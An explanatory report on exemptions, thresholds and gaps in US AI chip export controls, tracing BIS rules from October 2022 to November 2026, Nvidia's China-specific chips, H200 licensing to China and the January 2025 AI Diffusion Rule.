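# Exemptions and carve-outs in AI export controls and compute governance

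## What AI export controls and compute rules cover, and what counts as an exemption

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, mainly to keep the best ones from China. These chip controls are part of a wider set of policies, often called compute governance, that try to influence who builds powerful AI by regulating computing power ("compute"). Some of these policies restrict trade, while others require developers to report very large training runs to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the US trade restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology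 with both civilian and military uses.

None of these rules covers everything relevant to its purpose. An exemption, or carve-out, is a deliberate exclusion of an item, user, country or use from a rule that would otherwise cover it. A gap is something the rule never covered, because its drafters overlooked it or lacked the legal power to include it. Applying these definitions takes some knowledge of how the rules work.

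### Why governments regulate computing power

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to control at a border because once someone publishes a dataset or research paper, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts that episode with four properties of computing hardware: outsiders can detect it, its holder can keep others from using it, officials can quantify it, and few firms supply it.

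The H100, a data-center chip from the US designer Nvidia, is a common yardstick in this field. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Two people cannot use the same processing time at once, and whoever holds a chip can cut everyone else off by unplugging it. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed on a datasheet. A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. Compute also matters a good deal to the result of training. The amount developers used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and 2023.

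The same paper concedes several limits to this case. Finding a data center does not reveal which models run inside it. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Consumer chips keep improving, so a control that exempts them exempts more powerful chips each year. The argument about excludability also has a limit. A person can use a chip only by possessing it or renting time on it from someone who does, so the holder can keep others out. But the holder can also let others in, and a rule about possession leaves that choice with the holder.

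Governments and AI safety researchers also want export controls to serve different purposes, and how serious an omission is depends on the purpose. According to Lawfare's *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls on Technology*, BIS justified the October 2022 rule by pointing to Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance, and Jake Sullivan, then National Security Adviser, wanted the largest possible lead in advanced chips. Safety researchers worry about dangerous systems regardless of who builds them. Letting labs in an allied country buy chips freely only slightly reduces the United States' lead over China, but it does nothing to restrain a reckless developer in that country.

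### Where a rule can act

Rules can apply at six points between the chip factory and the finished model. Controls on chipmaking equipment could stop a country from producing its own advanced chips. They also keep the number of producers small, which *The Closing Window* (2026) argues makes new chips easier to track. Controls on the chips could deny a rival the hardware for large training runs. Licensing or registering data centers could show a government where the big clusters are and who operates them. Controls on rented compute could stop a buyer who cannot get chips from renting them abroad. Rules on training runs could give a government warning of a powerful model before its release. For this purpose, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training,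 could keep a finished model out of foreign hands, but weights are a file and, like data and algorithms, can be copied at almost no cost.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls beyond model weights to the use of models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a directive that required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

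*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that chip export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after the sale, detect its diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted party from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud or by pooling weaker chips. The paper concluded in April 2026 that the controls themselves provided none of these abilities. BIS has since written a rule for the cloud, but a rule does not by itself let officials verify compliance, which was the paper's concern.

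### How a US export license works

A distributor in Taiwan that wants to ship H100s to a customer abroad must first find out whether US law applies. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that US jurisdiction covers goods of US origin, anything that leaves from the United States, foreign goods with more than a small share of US content (generally 25%), and certain foreign "direct products" of US technology. This last category comes from the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product made wholly abroad, with no American parts, can fall under US control because its maker used American design software or American-designed machines. Without this rule, the chip controls would miss many of the chips they target, since so much fabrication happens outside the United States.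 However, each foreign direct product rule applies only to particular combinations of item, destination, user and use.

The exporter next classifies the item by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. The entries describe items by their technical features. Advanced chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. Exporters may classify items without BIS's help, according to the bureau's guidance.

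The exporter then checks the entry against the destination. For 3A090 chips, the important category is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the group consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. Since October 2023, the license requirement has also covered Country Groups D:1 and D:4, bringing the total to 43 countries, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau also needs a license for these chips, even for delivery elsewhere.

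Under the EAR's license exceptions, an exporter that meets stated conditions can export an item that normally requires a license without applying for one. For example, the version of entry 3A090 in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) makes an exception available for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, which in practice means top gaming cards.

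If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a license, and BIS decides under a published license review policy. Applicants should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, while the outcome is open under case-by-case review. The review policy gets less attention than the control list but can matter more. In January 2026, BIS revised the policy for certain chips bound for China, which changed the likely outcome of applications without changing the license requirement.

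End-use controls apply alongside list-based controls, and they depend on what somebody will do with an item rather than on what it is and where it is going. The exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" of a restricted use, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the EAR counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The remote access rule of November 2026 is one such control, and it requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than a set amount of computing power.

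### Total processing performance

To set limits BIS needs a number for how powerful a chip is. Its measure, since October 2023, is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets by convention count this as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 to get the headline speed on the datasheet. For an H100, that speed is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits, the chip performs half as many operations per second on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length thus stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different format.

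The main limit in entry 3A090 is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. The entry also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, roughly TPP divided by chip area, is high enough. Without this second test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small chips. For data centers, the limit in the November 2026 rule is a total TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s.

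TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance. The H100 and its successor, the H200, therefore have the same TPP, although the H200 has faster memory, which matters a great deal for running large models. BIS appears to have accounted for this in its January 2026 policy on sales to China, which paired a TPP ceiling of 21,000 with a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth.

### US chip controls, October 2022 to November 2026

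- October 2022: BIS requires licenses for advanced chips, and for the equipment to make them, going to China, as it recounts in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- October 2023: BIS drops its test of how fast chips communicate with each other, adopts TPP and performance density, and widens the list of countries.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and more chipmaking equipment.
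- January 2025: the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extends chip licensing to the whole world and, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, puts new controls on the weights of certain "closed-weight" models.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announces, days before most of the rule would have bound exporters, that it will not enforce it.
- November 2025: BIS suspends for one year a rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, a step it published as a Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) stay.
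- January 2026: BIS moves applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, requires licenses for chips bound for data centers that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access, and adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

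The rules changed direction more than once. A chip that needed no license one year could need one the next, and a rule could stay in the regulations for almost two years without anyone applying it. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* links that delay to the growth of data centers in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy.

### Five ways to fall outside a rule

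People tend to call all of these omissions loopholes. The word covers at least five different things.

| How something ends up outside | Example | Exemption or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from scope | The January 2025 control on model weights covered closed models only, so weights that anyone may download stayed outside it (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Exemption |
| License exception | The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception called Low Processing Performance for small chip orders (Holland & Knight) | Exemption |
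| Numerical threshold | Nvidia sold chips engineered to fall just below the October 2022 limits (Reuters) | Depends on what the drafters knew |
| Permissive licensing or non-enforcement | The Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (Reuters) | Exemption in effect |
| Lack of legal authority | The export control statute speaks of exporting and transferring items, and renting out a chip moves no item (BIS) | Gap |

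Exclusions and license exceptions are easy to assess because they are written into the text, usually with a reason that can be evaluated.

Permissive licensing leaves the control list unchanged. The chips stay on it and still require a license, but the government approves their export. Because an official decided that they could leave, it makes sense, for the purpose of assigning responsibility, to treat each approval as an exemption for a single application. An announced refusal to enforce a rule is the same kind of decision. Smuggling is different because no official has excused the shipments. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia chips. The rule covered those shipments, so if the charges are right, the failure was in detection.

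Rented compute looks like the clearest gap, since the statute gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of items. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that physical export controls do not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), and the House passed his bill to extend them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as an attempt to clarify that US authority covers certain kinds of remote access to computers inside the United States.

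Yet in November 2026 BIS acted without waiting for the bill. It required a license for shipping chips to the data center, which it clearly had authority to do, and did not regulate the rental contract. Holland & Knight report that BIS also claimed an older control had always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, even when that company was only the main remote user. If BIS is right, some of what the industry took for a gap in the rules was a violation all along. If it is wrong, BIS could still have restricted much of the offshore rental business years earlier. BIS did lack authority over chips that never leave an American data center, because no export takes place, but that is a weaker excuse for not acting on chips shipped to Singapore.

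This is why the labels matter when assigning blame. Where BIS lacks authority, the complaint belongs with Congress. Where BIS or the White House wrote an exemption, they can withdraw it and should explain why they wanted it. Critics who call licensed sales to China a loophole mistake a policy decision for a drafting error. Officials make the opposite mistake, which is more convenient for them, when they describe every offshore rental as beyond their authority.

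Numerical thresholds are the hardest to classify. Any threshold leaves something below it, and nobody would call a phone processor exempt from a rule about data-center chips. The harder case is a chip that a manufacturer redesigns to score just under the limit. If the drafters failed to foresee such a chip, the rule has a gap. If they knew it was coming, or learned of it later and left the limit unchanged, their inaction starts to look like an exemption. The rule's text is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing when the chip went on sale, when BIS found out what it could do, and how long BIS took to respond.

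## Chips below the limit and chips sold under license: from the A800 to the H200

About a month after the October 2022 rule, Nvidia offered China a chip that fell outside it. The rule covered a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic speed, on a measure much like the later total processing performance (TPP), and had links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's A100, then the usual chip in AI data centers, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that keep exchanging intermediate results, and chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting.

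A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed and slowed the links between chips. In November 2022 it confirmed that it was selling the A800, an A100 with links of 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s and called the result the H800. Chinese companies could now buy a chip with the same AI arithmetic speed as the best one on the market, and good engineering could make up for part of the lost link speed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, scheduling the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit.

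BIS may not have foreseen the A800 when it wrote the rule, so the gap may have been unintended at first. But BIS left the limits unchanged for eleven months after Nvidia publicly described the chip. Some of that delay was unavoidable because rewriting a technical rule takes time, but by mid-2023 the A800 and H800 had something close to an exemption.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a license for China. This ended license-free sales of the A800 and H800. BIS also added a lower tier for data-center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

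Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. These fall below the limits by 32 points and about 10 percent, respectively. BIS had asked for a chip with far less arithmetic speed, and the H20 has less than a sixth of an H100's, though one could still call the design evasion. BIS had not limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory.

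The table compares the H20 with the H800, the H200 and the B200, a chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. The TPP figures are approximate and based on each chip's 8-bit speed.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Applicable limit for China | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | October 2022: score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | No license needed until October 2023, because its links ran at 400 GB/s |
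| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 GB/s | October 2023: TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 with high density | No license needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | January 2026: TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s | License needed, case-by-case review |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | January 2026: above both ceilings | License needed, presumption of denial |

The H20 reads from memory faster than the H800, which is why it does well at inference (running a finished model). For example, a model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word) for one user, the chip has to read essentially all of those weights and perform about two operations with each. An H20 can read 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second and an H800 about 48 times, so the H20 answers this user faster. The H20's arithmetic units could handle about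 2,000 tokens a second, so they are idle most of the time, and faster units would be idle even longer.

The advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once, because one pass through the weights can then produce a token for each of them. By the same simplified calculation, which ignores the memory that each conversation uses, an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and an H800 at about 300. Training also depends heavily on arithmetic. Tom's Hardware, in *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, put the H100 at 3.3 to 6.69 times the H20's speed, depending on the number format. A limit on TPP alone therefore restrained Chinese training much more than it restrained Chinese inference.

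### Gaming cards and the notified exception

BIS set looser limits for consumer graphics cards. The lower tier of the 2023 limits does not apply to chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Such chips are controlled only at a TPP of 4,800 or more, and even then they qualify for Notified Advanced Computing, a license exception that BIS created in the same rule. To use it for China, an exporter must notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to hear whether it may ship. BIS said it wanted to let ordinary consumer sales continue while still getting some information about where the fastest gaming cards went.

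Data-center chips in the lower tier qualify for the same exception. If the H20 had scored 2,400, Nvidia could have tried to sell it by notifying BIS, without applying for a license. Nvidia preferred to keep the H20 below that score, and it made the same choice with its top gaming card, the RTX 4090. That card scored about 5,300, so for China the company built a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, which scored just below 4,800.

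The weak point of this treatment is the phrase "designed or marketed", which depends on the seller's intent, while buyers may use the chips for something else. In October 2026 The Indian Express, in *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, carried a Reuters report that the three Chinese internet companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards. Nvidia sells the card for professional workstations, but the buyers wanted it mainly for inference. They may receive far fewer cards than they ordered, since one source said that Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they asked for.

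### From limits to permission

In April 2025 the government notified Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The government had not first published a new threshold, and the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) that the government cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, faced the same requirement for its MI308.

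The supercomputer worry had some basis, because the EAR had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022, even chips below the limits for individual chips, and enough H20s in one place could count as a supercomputer. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, later cited reports that Tencent had trained a large model on H20s. According to Tom's Hardware, that would have required a cluster big enough to meet the definition of a supercomputer.

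The stop lasted three months. In July 2025 the administration agreed to let both companies resume sales, and in August the companies agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue. The legal basis for this was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for processing license applications. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China*, suggested that Congress might examine whether the government had authority to take the money. It also reported that former officials were concerned about trading national security decisions for revenue.

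H20 sales produced little revenue to share. Chinese regulators had questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15 percent share would be about $7.5 million.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the U.S. government. Nvidia had not redesigned the H200 to fit under an export limit, and the chip has more than six times the H20's TPP and faster memory.

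The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into its January 2026 rule on case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200 as an example, falls just under both of the rule's limits, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. BIS drew these limits around chips that the companies already sold, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to fit the government's limits.

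An applicant must meet a long list of conditions to get this review:

- The sale must not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The chips may not go to military users or uses, and the buyer must screen anyone to whom it gives remote access.
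- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The cap on volume is looser than it sounds because it is based on all American sales of the product since its launch, so the cap is high for a chip that has sold well for years. If Nvidia had shipped a million units of a chip to American customers, it could apply to send half a million to China.

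The government collects the 25% charge as an import tariff, and the rule does not mention it. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States get the more lenient review. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as Covington explains in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips must therefore enter the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and the laboratory tests them, before they can go to China. A tariff on imports also looks easier to defend in court than a charge on exports, whatever its purpose.

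Under the rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' data centers outside China and Macau. A company such as Tencent therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for Shenzhen than for Singapore, even though American officials could inspect the chips more easily in Singapore.

### What BIS approved and what arrived

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast used a power in the export control statute to publish them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the exact figure for December 2025 to May 2026 is 879,868.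 BIS thus approved about a quarter of the chips requested. The committee also said that some of Nvidia's requests involved intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling.

Many of the approvals that Mathur lists are for exactly 75,000 chips from one supplier to one buyer, which suggests a standard ceiling. ByteDance, for example, could buy about 75,000 chips from Nvidia and about 75,000 more from AMD. One approval of that size covers a hundred times the computing power at which the November 2026 remote access rule starts to restrict a foreign data center.

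Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says support the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the nearly 879,000 chips approved. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted whether the Commerce Department had done "any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The department replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

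Commerce can partly defend approving chips for companies on the Pentagon's list. The January rule bars military users as the EAR defines them, and the Pentagon's separate list does not by itself block a license. Some buyers also joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, as Inquisitr notes in *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But Tencent had been on it since January 2025, and BIS approved more chips for Tencent than for any of the other three.

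Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that "very few" H200s had gone to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). Two unnamed people told Reuters that by November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). One person said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

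The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, a total that covers the whole Hopper generation, including the H200. Even at $20,000 a chip, probably a low price, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 H200s. Perhaps most of the stockpile arrived after the quarter ended, or Nvidia had not yet booked the sales, or the sources overstated the number. If the sources were right, Washington has already released most of the licensed Nvidia chips, and only a Chinese import policy, which Beijing can change at any time, keeps them out of mainland data centers.

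On November 17, two days before the committee published its records, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* in Financial Express. BIS had not withdrawn the January policy.

### Would American chips hold back Huawei?

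The administration argued that the H200 was generations behind the latest technology (Axios, *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026) and that selling it would help the United States. Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made a similar case while lobbying for the change. Chinese developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, takes time and money. If they can keep buying Nvidia chips, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei loses revenue and the customers who would help it improve its products.

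Some of the evidence supports this. Chinese companies preferred the H20 partly because of CUDA, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei has gained market share under the controls, and Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI data-center market had fallen from a near monopoly to effectively nothing.

The argument depends, however, on Chinese companies being free to choose. By July 2026, Chinese officials were telling them that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training but should favor Chinese chips for inference, according to a report in The Information relayed by AsiaOne. Officials might permit fewer than 200,000 in total. Beijing was letting in American chips where Huawei's were weakest and protecting Huawei's sales elsewhere, which is roughly the opposite of what the administration wanted. On the day BIS announced the January rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process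 Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) had already cited a remark by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200.

The effect of selling H200s also depends on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to China's supply. American controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Huawei can make. If it could meet all of China's demand, each H200 sold might replace some of its sales. Moolenaar's side of the debate cited an estimate that Huawei's manufacturer would produce about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2025. That estimate rests on an assumption about the previous year's output and may be too low for 2026. If it is even roughly right, though, Huawei can sell every chip it makes, and 880,000 American chips would mostly add to China's total.

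The critics' strongest evidence is that Chinese developers are short of chips. In December 2025 a group of Democratic senators noted that DeepSeek had just called its lack of advanced chips its biggest obstacle in competing with American companies, as Lokmat Times reported in *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025). A company that wants to buy chips has an interest in saying this, but prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October 2026, according to AsiaOne, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

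The evidence on military use is thinner. In a letter that Fox News covered in *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the Justice Department had called such chips "integral to modern military applications". This shows that armed forces can use the chips, but not that the approved buyers would supply them to an army. Within days of the January rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee was worried enough to vote 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to tighten licensing.

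Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the H200 with. It is old compared with Nvidia's newest chips but very good compared with anything Huawei can make in quantity, and the comparison with Huawei is the one that matters to a Chinese company deciding what to buy. In August 2025 Moolenaar proposed basing the export limit on what China can make. *US lawmaker urges rolling restrictions on AI chip exports* (Lokmat Times, 2025) describes a limit that would always sit slightly above the best chip China can mass-produce, with exports stopping short of giving China more than 10% of American AI computing power. Such a limit would give Chinese companies a reason to buy American chips while adding little to what they could do without them. But BIS would have to know what Chinese factories can make, which Huawei has strong reason to hide, and would have to move the limit each time that changed.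 BIS took eleven months to act on the A800, even though Nvidia had discussed that chip in public.

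## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: exceptions for allies, small orders and approved companies

Before January 2025, an American company could sell any number of H100s to ordinary customers in India, Brazil or Poland without a license. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the chip controls covered about 40 countries, plus companies from the arms-embargoed countries among them, wherever those companies operated. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license for advanced chips going to any country but included exceptions that most buyers could use.

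BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the rule, gives reasons that go beyond China. It cites government assessments that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks. It also says the same models could bring large benefits if trusted companies ran them under secure conditions. BIS therefore wanted some control over where large clusters of chips went and who operated them. For the same reason, it required a license for the weights of the most powerful closed models.

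### Three groups of countries

The rule divided countries into three groups, which lawyers soon called tiers. The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 allied destinations. These were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The third tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, where the near-total ban on advanced chips continued. All other countries were in the second tier. For many of them, BIS would presume approval of license applications until the country reached a cap on total computing power, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

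According to Dealbreaker's *White House Tries to Tighten AI Export Controls Amidst Industry Outrage*, the US government considered the 18 countries both friendly and strict enough about their own exports to keep chips from reaching China. The list excluded the European Union's other 17 members, including Poland, a NATO ally.

### What each exception allowed

The exception for allies, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, had no limit on quantity. The recipient, its headquarters and its ultimate parent all had to be in listed destinations. A German company could use the exception to fill a data center in Frankfurt with H100s, but an Emirati company building in the same city could not. The exception let BIS leave most existing trade alone, at the risk that an allied company would use the chips recklessly or rent them to someone who could not have bought them.

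License Exception Low Processing Performance covered small orders. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) set the limit at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit allowed about 1,700 H100s. This relaxed the rules for buyers in most of the Middle East, who had previously needed a license for even one such chip. A senior official told reporters that the rule would remove long delays for small quantities.

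Under the exception for small orders, one recipient could have imported more than four-fifths of the computing power of DeepSeek's V3 training cluster each year without a license.

BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group shared one allowance and could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it had not used up the allowance, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. Recipients could not use the exception to pass chips on to someone else in the same country.

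But the exception had no limit on the number of recipients. Fifty companies with separate owners could each have claimed 1,700 H100s, for a total of 85,000 a year, and a smuggler can create separate owners on paper. BIS would have had to notice the pattern in fifty certificates, each written by the buyer about itself. Smugglers were already active, probably on a significant scale, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank.

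License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing let companies move chips through the supply chain without a license for each shipment. A chip may cross several borders for packaging, testing and assembly into servers before it reaches the customer, and licensing each crossing would have caused delays. The exception covered private companies outside the embargoed countries if they had no parent company there and the end use was developing, producing or storing the chips. BIS accepted the risk that someone might divert valuable chips from foreign warehouses.

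Companies that wanted to build large data centers in middle-tier countries could apply for approval as operators. A "universal" operator had to be headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allied destinations, and needed only one authorization to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and the allied destinations, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country.

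An operator that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could place 250,000 outside the first tier, with at most 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed to build in at least four countries to place all 250,000. The limits kept most of the computing power on allied territory, but 70,000 H100s in one middle-tier country is still a very large cluster.

A "national" operator could come from any country outside the embargoed group. BIS approved it for particular locations and capped its total computing power. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, this cap was separate from the host country's, so an approved company did not reduce the amount available to others there. Both kinds of operator had to meet strict rules on physical security, staff and suppliers, including FedRAMP High, a US government standard for protecting sensitive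 data in the cloud. BIS relied on audits and company commitments for these operators, whereas the other exceptions relied on location and ownership.

Percentage limits favor companies that are already large. An operator with 100,000 H100s could put only 7,000 of them in Malaysia, a tenth of what an operator with a million could. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) presents Microsoft as a winner and Oracle as a loser in its headline, "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears".

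### The objections

On January 5, before the rule was published, Oracle vice president Ken Glueck wrote that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent and hand it to the Chinese. He had apparently seen a late draft. Nvidia's Ned Finkle called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" and appealed to the incoming president. The Semiconductor Industry Association said it was "deeply disappointed", as Dealbreaker reported.

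Glueck's figure is hard to reconcile with a rule that left sales to the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe uncapped. The worry behind it was more reasonable, because a middle-tier government that could not count on American chips would have a reason to look for chips elsewhere. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (Cooper, 2025) reports that seven Republican senators made this argument to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in April 2025, warning that countries would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes.

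Governments in the middle tier complained about their rank as much as about supply. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from American partners and allies as well as from industry. The Trump administration later made the same complaint, saying that the rule had hurt relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status" (quoted by Kharon, a risk-analysis company).

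The Biden administration replied that the rule made exporting easier for most buyers. Jake Sullivan said the government had to protect the American lead and spread the benefits of American AI, including through data centers abroad. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo pointed to the 120-day public comment period and said she hoped the next administration would use it.

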